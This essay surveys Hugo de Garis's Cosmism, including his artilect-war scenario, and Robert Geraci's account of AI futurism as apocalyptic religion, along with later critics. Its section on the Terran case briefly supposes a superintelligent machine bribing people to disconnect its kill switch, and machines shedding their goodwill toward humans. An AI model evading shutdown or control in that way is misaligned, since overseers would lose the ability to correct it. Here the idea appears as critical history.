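# Hugo de Garis's Cosmism and Robert Geraci's reading of AI futurism as religion

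## De Garis's case for building godlike machines, 1989 to 2011

Cosmism is the view that humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than itself, even at the risk that they will wipe it out. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist born in 1947, named the view and developed its arguments while trying to build what he called artificial brains. He openly proclaimed Cosmism as a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who reads popular books on AI as a continuation of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions, later took an interest in de Garis's writings. Other writers then treated the resemblance between AI futurism and religion as a reason to distrust forecasts about AI.

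Two other philosophies share the name. Russian cosmism grew from the ideas of Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian who believed that humanity's common task was to resurrect the dead through science and settle space. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel adopted the Russian term in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) for a practical philosophy of growth, joy and choice. Unlike de Garis, neither Goertzel nor the Russians defined a Cosmist by willingness to risk human extinction.

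### The brain builder

De Garis trained in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked in the computer industry in Belgium, and at about forty began a doctorate in AI in Brussels. In *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book-length manuscript whose wording may differ from the edition published in 2005, he explains the method he developed in Brussels. He took sixteen simulated neurons, linked each to all sixteen, and wrote the strengths of the 256 links as a string of 2,048 bits. A program made a hundred random strings, used each resulting network to drive a pair of stick legs, and measured how far the legs walked. It kept the strings that walked furthest, copied them with small random changes, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. The legs eventually walked, driven by a network that no one had designed.

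In Japan in 1993 he announced that he would use this approach to build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By then, the engineer Michael Korkin had built the CAM-Brain Machine for the project, a $500,000 computer made from reprogrammable chips. It could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds, but it had room for only some 75 million neurons in all. The modules did not always evolve as intended, and de Garis admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show visitors. *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the manuscript, describes his next project, a four-year effort in China to assemble a brain from 15,000 evolved modules on a budget of 3 million yuan. He retired in 2010.

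### The argument before the religion

De Garis set out the core of his position before any of these machines existed, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989 for a philosophy journal. He used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine whose intelligence could be orders of magnitude above the human level. He worried about machines able to modify themselves. Such a machine would have to improve by trial and error, as evolution does, and any random change might remove whatever had made it well disposed towards people. Humans would not be intelligent enough to foresee the effect. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans, would be useless here, since a machine that rewrites itself at random can rewrite its laws too.

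In the essay, de Garis also asks how a machine that alters its own highest-level structures would judge whether the result was an improvement. He never solved this puzzle. In biology the test of improvement is survival, and he suspected that an artilect might have no other.

He expected people to divide over artilects as they had over capitalism and communism. "Cosmists" would let artilects evolve freely, while "Terras", whom he later called Terrans, would forbid them. Cosmists could argue that humanity might have a duty to start the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. Military rivals would also be afraid to stop developing artilects. These texts already contain most of the ideas in his later books, but not awe, worship or gods. The religious themes appear about a decade after the forecast, which is relevant to any claim that religious longing produced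 it.

By 2008 de Garis had added a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. In the manuscript he had treated them as a subgroup of the Cosmists, partly to keep his story simple.

### The arithmetic

How much more intelligent than people would an artilect be? The answer in the 2008 paper starts from an estimate of the brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections to others, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second:

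10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

To estimate the machine's speed, de Garis extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores a single bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), together they switch about 10³⁹ times a second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. That is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. Computing methods that give off no heat would remove the limit on size, so an artilect could be as big as an asteroid and switch 10⁵² times a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

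De Garis's exponents vary from text to text. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) put the asteroid at 10⁵⁵, a thousand times the later figure, although the 10³⁶ atoms it assumed would make only 10⁵¹ switches at the speed de Garis gave. These inconsistencies don't weaken his case, because all of these numbers are far larger than 10¹⁶.

The main difficulty with these numbers is that a switching rate measures how much activity a lump of matter can support, not what that activity accomplishes. Atoms flipping at random would score as high as atoms doing physics. De Garis recognized this in the 2001 essay, where he wrote that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and called them prerequisites. In 2008 he gave a counterexample himself, noting that the best supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ bits a second but were nowhere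 near intelligent by human standards.

De Garis expected neuroscience to close the gap. Molecule-sized robots would explore the living brain and map its circuits, and engineers would simulate a whole brain in hardware and experiment on it. Theorists would use the results to develop an "intelligence theory" in which the human mind is just one data point among many possible. The theory would explain why some people are more intelligent than others and how to surpass them all. Builders would then use each discovery in their next product.

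This is a forecast of discoveries, and unlike his hardware forecast, it has no numbers to support it. When critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted that computation alone could produce a conscious mind, de Garis answered that nature assembles intelligent beings out of molecules in every pregnancy, so it can be done. That argument has some force for machines of human ability, but it doesn't support a factor of 10²⁴, since nature has never built anything like that. His other answer was to evolve the machines without understanding how they worked, as with the stick legs. But the legs improved because a program could measure how far they walked, and he never described a comparable measurement for a mind far above his own.

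He also said that quantum computers would make his figures far too small, because they could often perform 2ᴺ operations at once with N bits. This overstates their power, since reading out a quantum register yields only one result and the known exponential speedups apply only to problems with a suitable structure.

### Six arguments for Cosmism

The manuscript gives six arguments, in what de Garis considered their order of strength. The first is the "big picture". Human beings live about eighty years on one planet of one star among some 200 billion in the galaxy, and on that scale their disappearance would hardly register. An immortal artilect could explore the universe and understand it. De Garis imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who tampers with the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures, and there is never an Einstein or a Beethoven. Evolution was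 bad for the bacteria, yet most people would call the visitor's act a tragedy, and de Garis thought banning artilects would be the same act.

The bacteria story is a better argument than the astronomy. If people are insignificant in the universe because they are small and short-lived, artilects are equally insignificant, and this gives no reason to prefer either. The argument also needs the premise that worth rises roughly in proportion to intelligence. De Garis accepted this premise in the 2001 essay, where he valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He did not argue for that ratio, and a reader who rejects it can accept all his astronomy and remain a Terran.

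The second argument, "scientific religion", is more personal. De Garis dismissed the souls, miracles, virgin births and resurrections of traditional faiths as pre-scientific superstitions. Yet in his fifties he found himself more interested in religion than before. Friends were dying, and his second wife had died of lung cancer about a year earlier, at 62. He read about the biology of ageing and thought about his own death. He observed that nearly every known culture had invented gods, and he took this as evidence that no one of them was true but that the hunger for religion was real and widespread. He felt that hunger too, and looking at photographs of galaxies partly satisfied it.

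From there he reasoned his way towards the artilect. He saw death as a program in the cells, which biologists might rewrite. Someone who could become immortal might as well become a little cleverer, then a million times cleverer, and then a god. But he thought that in an asteroid-sized mind the original person would be a negligible speck, and "I" would no longer mean the same thing. He therefore saw no need to go through the stages, since one could build the artilect from scratch and regard it as a child. His religion grew out of his thoughts about death but did not offer him an escape from it. He expected to die decades before any true artilect existed, and compared the artilect to a pyramid, something a mortal leaves behind.

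De Garis writes that he was deeply moved the day the phrase "Cosmism as a scientific religion" occurred to him. In the manuscript he calls Cosmism "a kind of religion" and the artilect "a kind of god", and often puts the word "religious" in quotation marks. Elsewhere in the same manuscript he says without qualification that Cosmism is a religion for him, and a very powerful one. The 2008 paper returns to "a kind of religion" and adds that most Cosmists are not religious in the ordinary sense. The religion he describes offers a feeling of awe and a purpose to live for, but he prescribes no rites or rules of conduct. He requires the doctrine to be compatible with science, which he regards as its great advantage over the older faiths.

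In his third argument, "Building artilect gods", de Garis presented artilects as deserving this awe. An artilect could rearrange its own matter, run evolutionary experiments on parts of itself and incorporate the successful results. By the manuscript's figures, an artilect of 10⁴⁰ atoms could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lifetimes in one second. De Garis called such a being an object of worship for someone in his profession, worthier than the traditional gods because people could actually build it. He hoped to be the "prophet" of this dream.

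De Garis also thought that Cosmism's strength as a religion would make it dangerous. Islam had energised the Arabs of the seventh century, and Christianity and Buddhism had directed billions of lives, but religions that strong had also produced crusades. He expected Cosmism to produce fanatics too, and predicted that they and the fearful Terrans would go to war with the weapons of the late twenty-first century.

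The two religious arguments explain why people might want artilects badly enough to build them. De Garis claimed that if many scientists felt as he did, artilects were more likely to be built. The arguments are not evidence that artilects are possible, and he did not present them as such. He relied on the arithmetic and the neuroscience for that.

The remaining three arguments are also largely predictions about behaviour. "Human striving" is the argument that evolution made people curious, and that they will build the artilect just as they climbed Everest. Under "economic momentum", de Garis predicted that too many livelihoods would depend on household robots, teaching machines and conversational computers for those industries to be halted. "Military momentum" would come from rivalry between the United States and China, because neither defence ministry could let the other have the cleverer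 soldier robots. He thought popular protest might slow the commercial laboratories but would drive the military ones into secrecy. He called the economic and military arguments passive. They concern whether artilects will be built, and a Terran could accept both with dismay.

### The Terran case and the war

The Terrans base their main argument against building artilects on de Garis's own engineering. Brains are too complex to design, so builders will have to evolve them, and nobody understands an evolved circuit well enough to predict what it will do, as de Garis said of his own modules. So no one can quantify the risk that an artilect will come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes. De Garis has the Terrans conclude that, because the whole species could be lost, the only acceptable risk is zero, which means never building artilects.

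De Garis rejected the usual remedies. A kill switch might work on an isolated machine, but destroying a network on which the economy depends would do too much damage, and a clever artilect could bribe someone to disconnect the switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer. Factory tests are dangerous if the machine might suddenly become much more intelligent. Sending the Cosmists to a distant planet would fail because artilects could come back.

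De Garis thought the Cyborg option would fail as well, because it would keep the peace only if everyone converted at the same rate. If a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry were added to a brain, the human part would contribute only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the processing. He imagined a mother who has such circuitry put into her newborn and finds that she has, in effect, replaced the child with something alien. He thought Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as artilects and fear them more, because Cyborgs would look human from a distance.

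De Garis argued from the zero-risk principle that the Terrans must kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs before artilects exist, because afterward the Terrans cannot win. He expected the Cosmists to foresee this and arm themselves. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists strike back. The 2001 manuscript has a more elaborate plot, which he labelled speculation. An accident with a smart machine leads to a worldwide ban, and a few hundred Cosmists, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order, retreat to an asteroid and develop weapons there.

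The scenario depends on slow progress. One correspondent pointed out that if machines went from promising to superhuman in a few years, they would settle the question before anyone had formed a party. De Garis said that this criticism had made him think more than any other, and agreed that if machines advanced that fast, there would be no artilect debate and no war between humans. He replied that understanding the brain would take many decades, so people would have time to see their household robots improve and to grow afraid of them.

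De Garis based his estimate of the death toll on a graph. It shows about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in an artilect war. The last point is his own prediction. The arithmetic works, since deaths rose fifty- to a hundredfold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, and the same growth for another 130 years gives between 2.5 and 10 billion in about 2075. But the trend is based on only three wars, each chosen because it was enormous. It leaves out every smaller war and the six decades after 1945, in which no war killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At best, the graph indicates how deadly a great war might be if one occurred, not whether one will occur.

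### The votes, and his own

At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked his audiences to vote. In 2008 he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the results were near 50/50, or 60/40 one way or the other. He suspected that people new to the subject were answering at random, so he put more of the horrors into his talks, but the split did not change. Conversations afterwards persuaded him that most people were torn, as he was.

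The people giving these opinions had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects by a man who builds artificial brains, and de Garis published no counts. Their answers do suggest that the Cosmist position is less eccentric than it sounds, though the support may not have outlasted the evening. De Garis took the even split as a sign that the conflict would be more bitter, but ambivalence could as easily make it less so, because people drawn to both sides are poor recruits for a war of extermination. He himself guessed that most of them would side with the Terrans when they had to choose.

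"So publicly I'm Terran", de Garis wrote, because he was raising the alarm, but he said he was privately a Cosmist. He wrote this in the first chapter of a book meant for the general public. He had been undecided for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for demanding a choice that he would not make himself. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he wrote of nightmares in which artilects killed his descendants. Even so, he saw no reason to stop work yet, because he expected machines near the human level to be decades away and useful robots to come first. When asked, in effect, whether he would go on if he knew that billions would die, he said that his Cosmist side would continue but the idea revolted the rest of him, and he did not resolve the conflict.

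### From Cosmism to deism

After he retired, de Garis argued in *From cosmism to deism* (2011) that artilects make a creator of the universe more plausible. The physicist Alan Guth had worked out in theory how one might make a new universe, and an artilect, with its vastly greater mind, might manage it in practice. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so civilisations around them could have built artilects long ago. An artilect in an earlier universe might therefore have made this one, and it would meet the definition of a deity. De Garis had toyed with this idea in the 2001 manuscript, but by 2011 he wanted scientists to take it seriously.

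He supported the idea of a manufactured universe with two arguments that do not depend on artilects. The first was that the constants of physics appear finely tuned to permit life, and the second was that the laws of nature are so mathematical that a mathematician might have written them. He acknowledged a rival explanation of the tuning, that there are countless universes with different laws and observers find themselves in one that permits them. The argument from artilects is a chain of possibilities, each depending on the one before. It establishes that a manufactured universe is conceivable if artilects are, but not that it is likely.

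The argument leads to a remote god, and de Garis remained as scornful as ever of theism, the belief in a deity who cares about individual people, which he called "ridiculous". He argued that wars and purges had killed 200 to 300 million people in the twentieth century, many of whom trusted a god to look after them. He added that humanity had existed for only a thousandth of one per cent of the age of the universe, which would be odd if the universe existed for its benefit. The biologist Richard Dawkins had objected that a designer would itself need explaining. De Garis replied that physicists had not refused to study atoms for fear of finding something smaller inside. He thought each artilect might owe its existence to an older one, in a branching tree of universes, but he did not claim to know where the first came from.

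## Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI, 2006 to 2010, and its critics

Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, argued that popular books on AI and robotics repeat a story about the end of the world that Jews and Christians told some two thousand years ago. He called this kind of writing "Apocalyptic AI". De Garis has only a small part in his account, which is based mainly on Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who, unlike de Garis, offered readers the prospect of living forever.

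Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He first wrote about moving minds into machines in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, and developed the idea in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil, who invented reading machines for blind people, brought it to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men hold that a person is a pattern of activity in the brain, so a computer running the same pattern would be the same person. Both expect computing power to grow exponentially until machine intelligence quickly passes the human level, at the point Kurzweil calls the Singularity. They think that by then engineers will understand the brain well enough to copy a mind into a machine.

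### The four elements

Geraci's list of parallels grew from three to four. The journal article *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) names three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a dualism of mind and body to the start of the list.

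In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) names 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation as the ancient side of his comparison. Their writers believed that God would soon defeat the forces that make good people suffer, and would found a kingdom free of evil.

In 4 Ezra, a Jewish work from the decades after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70 CE, an angel explains that God made two worlds. Geraci finds a similar split in Moravec and Kurzweil, between mind and body, software and hardware, and machine and biology. This is the loosest of the four parallels, because Moravec and Kurzweil divide the person, while the ancient writers divided history into a bad age and a good one, in which they generally expected the saved to have bodies.

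Alienation is easier to find on both sides. Ezra tells the angel that it would be better not to exist than to suffer without understanding why. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. But Ezra was mourning a conquered city, which is a different kind of grievance from having a poor memory.

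In Revelation, a new Jerusalem comes down from heaven, and there is no more death or pain. Moravec's equivalent is a "Mind Fire", in which machines spread across the universe and turn matter into thought. Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up". Geraci also sees a match in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the new Jerusalem. In Moravec's future, robots first provide people with a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to Eden, and minds leave biology behind only afterwards. The match is striking, though an engineer who had never read Revelation might also expect useful robots to come before superhuman ones.

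The new bodies are the closest parallel. Paul wrote that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and 2 Baruch promises the righteous the splendour of angels. Moravec and Kurzweil promise that uploaded minds will live first in robots and later in virtual bodies. They also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches in 2011, Geraci recounted that Kurzweil promises in a documentary to resurrect his father.

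The ancient authors trusted God to bring all this about. Summarizing Geraci's argument in *The Coming Kingdom*, Bishop (2021) points out that AI writers have no such guarantor, so they rely on evolution and technology. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially, serves much the same purpose as a divine plan.

### Religion without God

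Nearly all of these authors reject the God of the Bible, so Geraci needed a definition of religion that doesn't require a god. He took one from David Chidester, a historian of religions, who defines religion as the way people work out what it means to be human by comparison with the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists, who want to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology, count as religious under this definition because they compare people with the superhuman beings they hope to become.

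Geraci also borrowed Chidester's phrase "authentic fake" for fraudulent practices that still serve real religious functions, such as giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community.

The definition is very wide. De Garis's Terrans meet it as easily as his Cosmists do, since they too are arguing about what human beings are worth beside something greater. Calling Apocalyptic AI a religion in Chidester's sense therefore does little to distinguish it from its opponents. The phrase "authentic fake" is also a problem, because calling a practice fraudulent requires knowing that its promises are false, and Geraci declined to say whether those of Apocalyptic AI were. In *There and Back Again*, Geraci (2011) described authentic fakes more mildly, as "secular practices that do authentic religious work".

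Throughout this work, Geraci declines to judge the predictions. In the 2010 article he wrote that the promises matter because they shape public discussion, whether or not they are plausible. A year later, in Religion Dispatches, he called the question of whether Moravec and Kurzweil were correct "probably less important" than the growth of their following. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, again neither supports nor rejects "the old or the new forms of immortal salvation". The people who later used his description as an objection to AI forecasts were making an argument that he had not made.

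### Where de Garis comes in

In the 2010 article, Geraci calls the four books by Moravec and Kurzweil the principal texts of Apocalyptic AI. He lists de Garis among the writers who lend them support, together with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cyborg advocate Kevin Warwick and, to a lesser extent, the AI writer David Levy. In 2019, Geraci and Robinson mention de Garis only in an endnote, where they list him among the writers of "side contributions".

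Geraci cites the 2005 edition of *The Artilect War* to illustrate the need for a new religion, the expectation of robotic gods, and the idea that creatures made of protein will never think as well as machines. He also cites de Garis for the suggestion that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable, and for the view that the change would be morally good, though this view reflects only de Garis's Cosmist side.

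A larger theme in Geraci's work is that religion often hides in secular culture. He took this idea from the historian of religions Mircea Eliade, who had found camouflaged themes of transcendence in modern art. Geraci thought that hidden theology in popular science should come into the open for public debate. But he recognised that some popular science authors do not hide their theology. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits such authors with an intellectual honesty that commentators miss.

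De Garis is the clearest case of this openness, because he called Cosmism a religion and counted that as an argument for it. Geraci was not quite consistent on this point. Later in the same article, comparing the West with Japan, he writes that in recent years the sacred elements in Western technology "have all been camouflaged", although de Garis, whose work is in his bibliography, is a counterexample.

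### How well de Garis fits

Geraci does not compare de Garis with the pattern point by point in the article, so the comparison that follows is not his. De Garis fits the pattern in some respects but not in others.

De Garis fits Geraci's account best on alienation, because he emphasized the shortness of human life. He fits less well on dualism, because his artilect is a physical object and he didn't imagine mind escaping from matter. He divided humanity into two hostile camps, as apocalyptic writers divide the righteous from the wicked, but he felt that he belonged to both.

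De Garis also foresaw a glorious future, but for artilects rather than people. His Cosmists would at best have helped build that future without sharing in it, unlike the saints in Revelation, who live in the new Jerusalem.

The fourth element, a new body for the believer, is nearly absent. De Garis thought the Cyborg route naive and doubted that a person would survive becoming an artilect. He also accepted that Terrans, or the artilects themselves, might exterminate the Cosmists. Cosmists killed in the artilect war would not be resurrected, unlike Revelation's martyrs, who come back to life and reign with Christ. Geraci notes that Warwick and Levy depart from the promise of uploading, but he doesn't list de Garis as another exception. He even cites de Garis to support a sentence linking the Singularity to uploading.

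This gap is serious because Moravec and Kurzweil look most like Paul when they promise personal salvation. Without that promise, de Garis's religion resembles devotion to a cause that outlives its followers, which is common in politics and can be explained without an apocalypse.

On the other hand, de Garis describes a final war, which also appears in Revelation but is not one of Geraci's four elements. The likeness is only partial, because God's victory in Revelation is certain from the start, whereas de Garis's Terrans could win if they struck early enough.

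De Garis's Cosmism also includes worship, which Geraci's earlier article, *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), explains better than the four elements do. Geraci drew on the theologian Rudolf Otto, who held in 1917 that people meet the holy with both fear and fascination. They shudder at a power wholly unlike themselves and feel that they are nothing beside it, but are drawn to it because it offers salvation. Geraci found the same mixture in films such as *Metropolis* and *The Terminator*, where machines promise a life of ease and threaten to enslave or kill everyone. He noted that in science fiction, unlike with Otto's God, the promise never outweighs the threat. De Garis felt both awe and dread at the thought of artilects. Geraci was writing about fiction, but his analysis fits de Garis more closely than the comparison with Jewish and Christian apocalypse does.

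### How far the ideas had spread

Geraci also argued that Apocalyptic AI had become influential, but his evidence is uneven. He visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. But many of the older faculty knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students had come across the ideas in science fiction. Geraci concluded that the apocalyptic imagination permeates many robotics communities, though inconspicuously. A simpler reading is that roboticists knew of the ideas but didn't need them for their work, and Geraci himself says that robotics research does not depend on them.

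He also ran a survey, which he promoted on the hobby site robots.net and elsewhere. In it, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He doesn't give the number of respondents in the article, and people who answer a survey on a robotics site may read more about robots than other hobbyists do. The 30 percent figure also doesn't show how many of those readers believed what they read.

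The same caution applies to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. Most of the contributors thought machines equal to the brain were centuries away at the earliest, and only two essays favoured the Singularity. Geraci saw the report as evidence that engineers took the subject seriously. That is fair, but the contributors mostly argued against the Singularity.

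His evidence from government is stronger. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored conferences where, he writes, many participants openly accepted promises of uploading or of merging brains with computers. One organiser, William Sims Bainbridge, ran a programme at the foundation and helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, whose stated aims included mind uploading. Kurzweil spoke before Congress in favour of a national nanotechnology programme, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. So believers had access to public money and to legislators. Geraci also credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on nanotechnology. But he offers no way to separate their influence from that of others who wanted the money, which went to nanotechnology rather than uploading.

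For his book, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci did fieldwork in Second Life, an online world where users meet through virtual bodies. He reported that residents had adopted Apocalyptic AI as a worldview and that many already wished to live there, or somewhere similar, forever. This is his best evidence that the ideas play a religious role in ordinary people's lives, because it concerns how they lived and what they hoped for. But many of the events he attended were transhumanist seminars and meetings, whose participants are more likely than most residents to want to live permanently in a virtual world.

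### Likeness and descent

Two traditions can resemble each other because one came from the other, or because people facing similar difficulties reached similar answers. Geraci's evidence supports the resemblance well, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil. He often also claims that the AI beliefs came from the religious ones. In the abstract of the 2010 article, he writes that beliefs about transcendent machines and uploading "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". In 2024 he calls the belief in a radical break followed by immortal robot bodies "borrowed" from Christianity.

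Geraci supports this mainly by contrast with Japan. In Shinto, the sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. In the books on Japanese robotics that Geraci discusses, robots have a place in the existing sacred world, and nobody needs them to end it. He takes this as a sign that a society's religion shapes how its people imagine robots.

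The comparison is suggestive, but the two societies differ in much besides religion. Geraci calls the work on Japan "tentative first steps" and says it needs considerably more data. He also concedes that no one could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity, though he thinks the line of descent is clear in hindsight. That is weak evidence, because someone looking back can find precursors for almost anything. Better evidence would be a record of what Moravec and Kurzweil had read or learned as children, or a detail in their books that only an apocalyptic source would explain.

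Geraci himself supplied material for the rival explanation. In *Religion among Robots* he discusses a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that people invented gods because they wanted goods, such as immortality, that no human being could give them. He warns that the theory may be wildly inaccurate, but thinks it explains very well why people who have lost faith in God look to science for the same goods. If so, the wish not to die could have produced the ideas of both heaven and uploading, without either coming from the other. De Garis's case is weak evidence that AI futurism came from religion, since he made his forecast before he formed his religion.

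### Prisco and Ali

Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist whose essays Geraci discusses, wrote one of the earliest responses to the book and welcomed the religious label. In *Book Review*, Prisco (2010) recalls joining a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s and thinking he had found a powerful new religion. He kept this to himself because he expected the other members to throw him out for saying it.

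Prisco rejected the emphasis on dualism. He regards bodies and brains as good machines that obey the laws of physics, and thinks engineers will eventually build better ones. In his view, the transhumanist who hates the flesh is a caricature. Prisco was describing his own circle, so his account doesn't settle what Moravec meant in 1988. It also leaves part of the charge of dualism unanswered, since anyone who hopes to move a mind from one machine to another must think the mind can be separated from the first. But it does weaken the claim that these writers are unhappy in their bodies in the way Ezra was unhappy in the world, because a person can want a better body without feeling alienated from the one they have.

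Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, made a more fundamental criticism. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, 2019) starts from Geraci's own account of his method. Geraci had written that his kind of history should follow the connections among texts, gender, class, ethnicity and other factors, but that he would leave most of these aside. Ali found only two references to race in the works consulted. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are, since most of the people in the movement are white, male and Western. The idea of a purified future body also involves race, because skin has marked people's rank.

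Ali also covers history that Geraci passed over. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages, saw the Muslim ruler Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus held similar views and hoped to free Jerusalem from the infidel. The apocalyptic tradition that Geraci traces into AI was therefore also, for centuries, about enemies. Ali concludes from this that Apocalyptic AI, and talk of AI as a threat to human existence, may be a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving white dominance as non-white people contest it. The superior "transhuman" would take the place of the European who considered others less than human.

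The criticism of Geraci's omissions is convincing, and his own statement of method supports it. Chidester's definition mentions the subhuman as well as the superhuman, but Geraci wrote almost entirely about the superhuman. Ali's larger conclusion is much less well supported. The make-up of a movement doesn't show why people joined it, and tracing Kurzweil's ideas to the Crusades is open to the same doubt as tracing them to Revelation. Ali does allow for other motives, and claims only that anxiety about white decline contributed to transhumanism.

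Geraci did not contest the criticism. Ali's paper came out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England. In their introduction to the published conference papers, Geraci and Robinson call Ali's paper a "powerful remonstrance" and say it shows that critical race theory is vital to their field. They do not say whether they accept the claim about white dominance, or how the four elements would change if race were part of the analysis. By 2024 Geraci was writing that the study of religion had arisen as a tool of empire, and he compared refusing to let robots have a religion to the conduct of colonial regimes.

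## Whether a religious origin counts against a forecast: the debate from 2008 to 2022

Geraci declined to judge whether the forecasts he compared with apocalyptic scripture were true. Other writers treated the comparison as a reason to doubt the forecasts. They used it first against people who hoped to live forever as software, and later against people who feared that AI would kill everyone.

### From hope to fear

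Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, drew on Geraci to describe transhumanism as a mixture of the religious and the secular. A professor of modern Judaism, she considered one strand of the movement, the effort to improve people now with drugs, implants and genetic engineering, straightforwardly secular. She found the other strand, the hope that minds will live in machines, full of religious themes. She concluded that the movement as a whole functions as a religion because it has leaders, authoritative texts and a story about where history is going, and offers meaning to recruits. She cited de Garis alongside Moravec and Kurzweil as one of the engineers who expect machines to supersede people, but went on to describe only Moravec's and Kurzweil's version of salvation.

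Her account doesn't depend on the forecasts being false. She objected to the cost of enhancement research, which she said takes money from better causes. She also adopted the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that religious contributions to public debate may contain truths, which people can translate into language that everyone shares. On that view, people should translate a claim that has a religious source and then consider it.

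Scaruffi (2018) made the comparison in a more hostile setting, *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a book subtitled as an explanation of why the Singularity is not coming any time soon. In a chapter that cites Geraci, he presents belief in the Singularity as a new religion for people who lost their old ones to science. The chapter mainly lists parallels between the two. Scaruffi never argues that these parallels make the forecast false, but given the subtitle, readers will probably take them that way.

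The sociologist James Hughes had already extended the comparison to fear in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defined millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one. He found signs of it both in Kurzweil's hopes and in the alarm of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called on the world to give up dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Hughes wanted people who think about catastrophe to check themselves for four biases: too much optimism, too much pessimism, a belief that nothing anyone does will matter, and a belief that one person or group has a unique part to play. He was not judging the forecasts. He wrote that two people could agree about the biases and disagree about whether a given forecast showed them, and he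 thought the dread during the Cuban missile crisis was entirely warranted.

In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the comparison to attack *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the volume containing Hughes's chapter. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might quickly surpass humanity and then destroy it in pursuit of some trivial goal, such as making paper clips. People still circulate the text of Cegłowski's talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), which is on his website Idle Words, and Boing Boing summarised it in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

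Cegłowski called belief in this "Religion 2.0". He argued that believers imagine building a God instead of starting with one, so even atheists can have the comforts of faith. He described their imagined machine as all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil, and said that in their view time is short and they need money. He also listed four kinds of immortality that the belief offers: medicine that keeps the body young, brain scanning, reconstruction of the dead from other people's memories, and restoration from a backup if the world is already a simulation.

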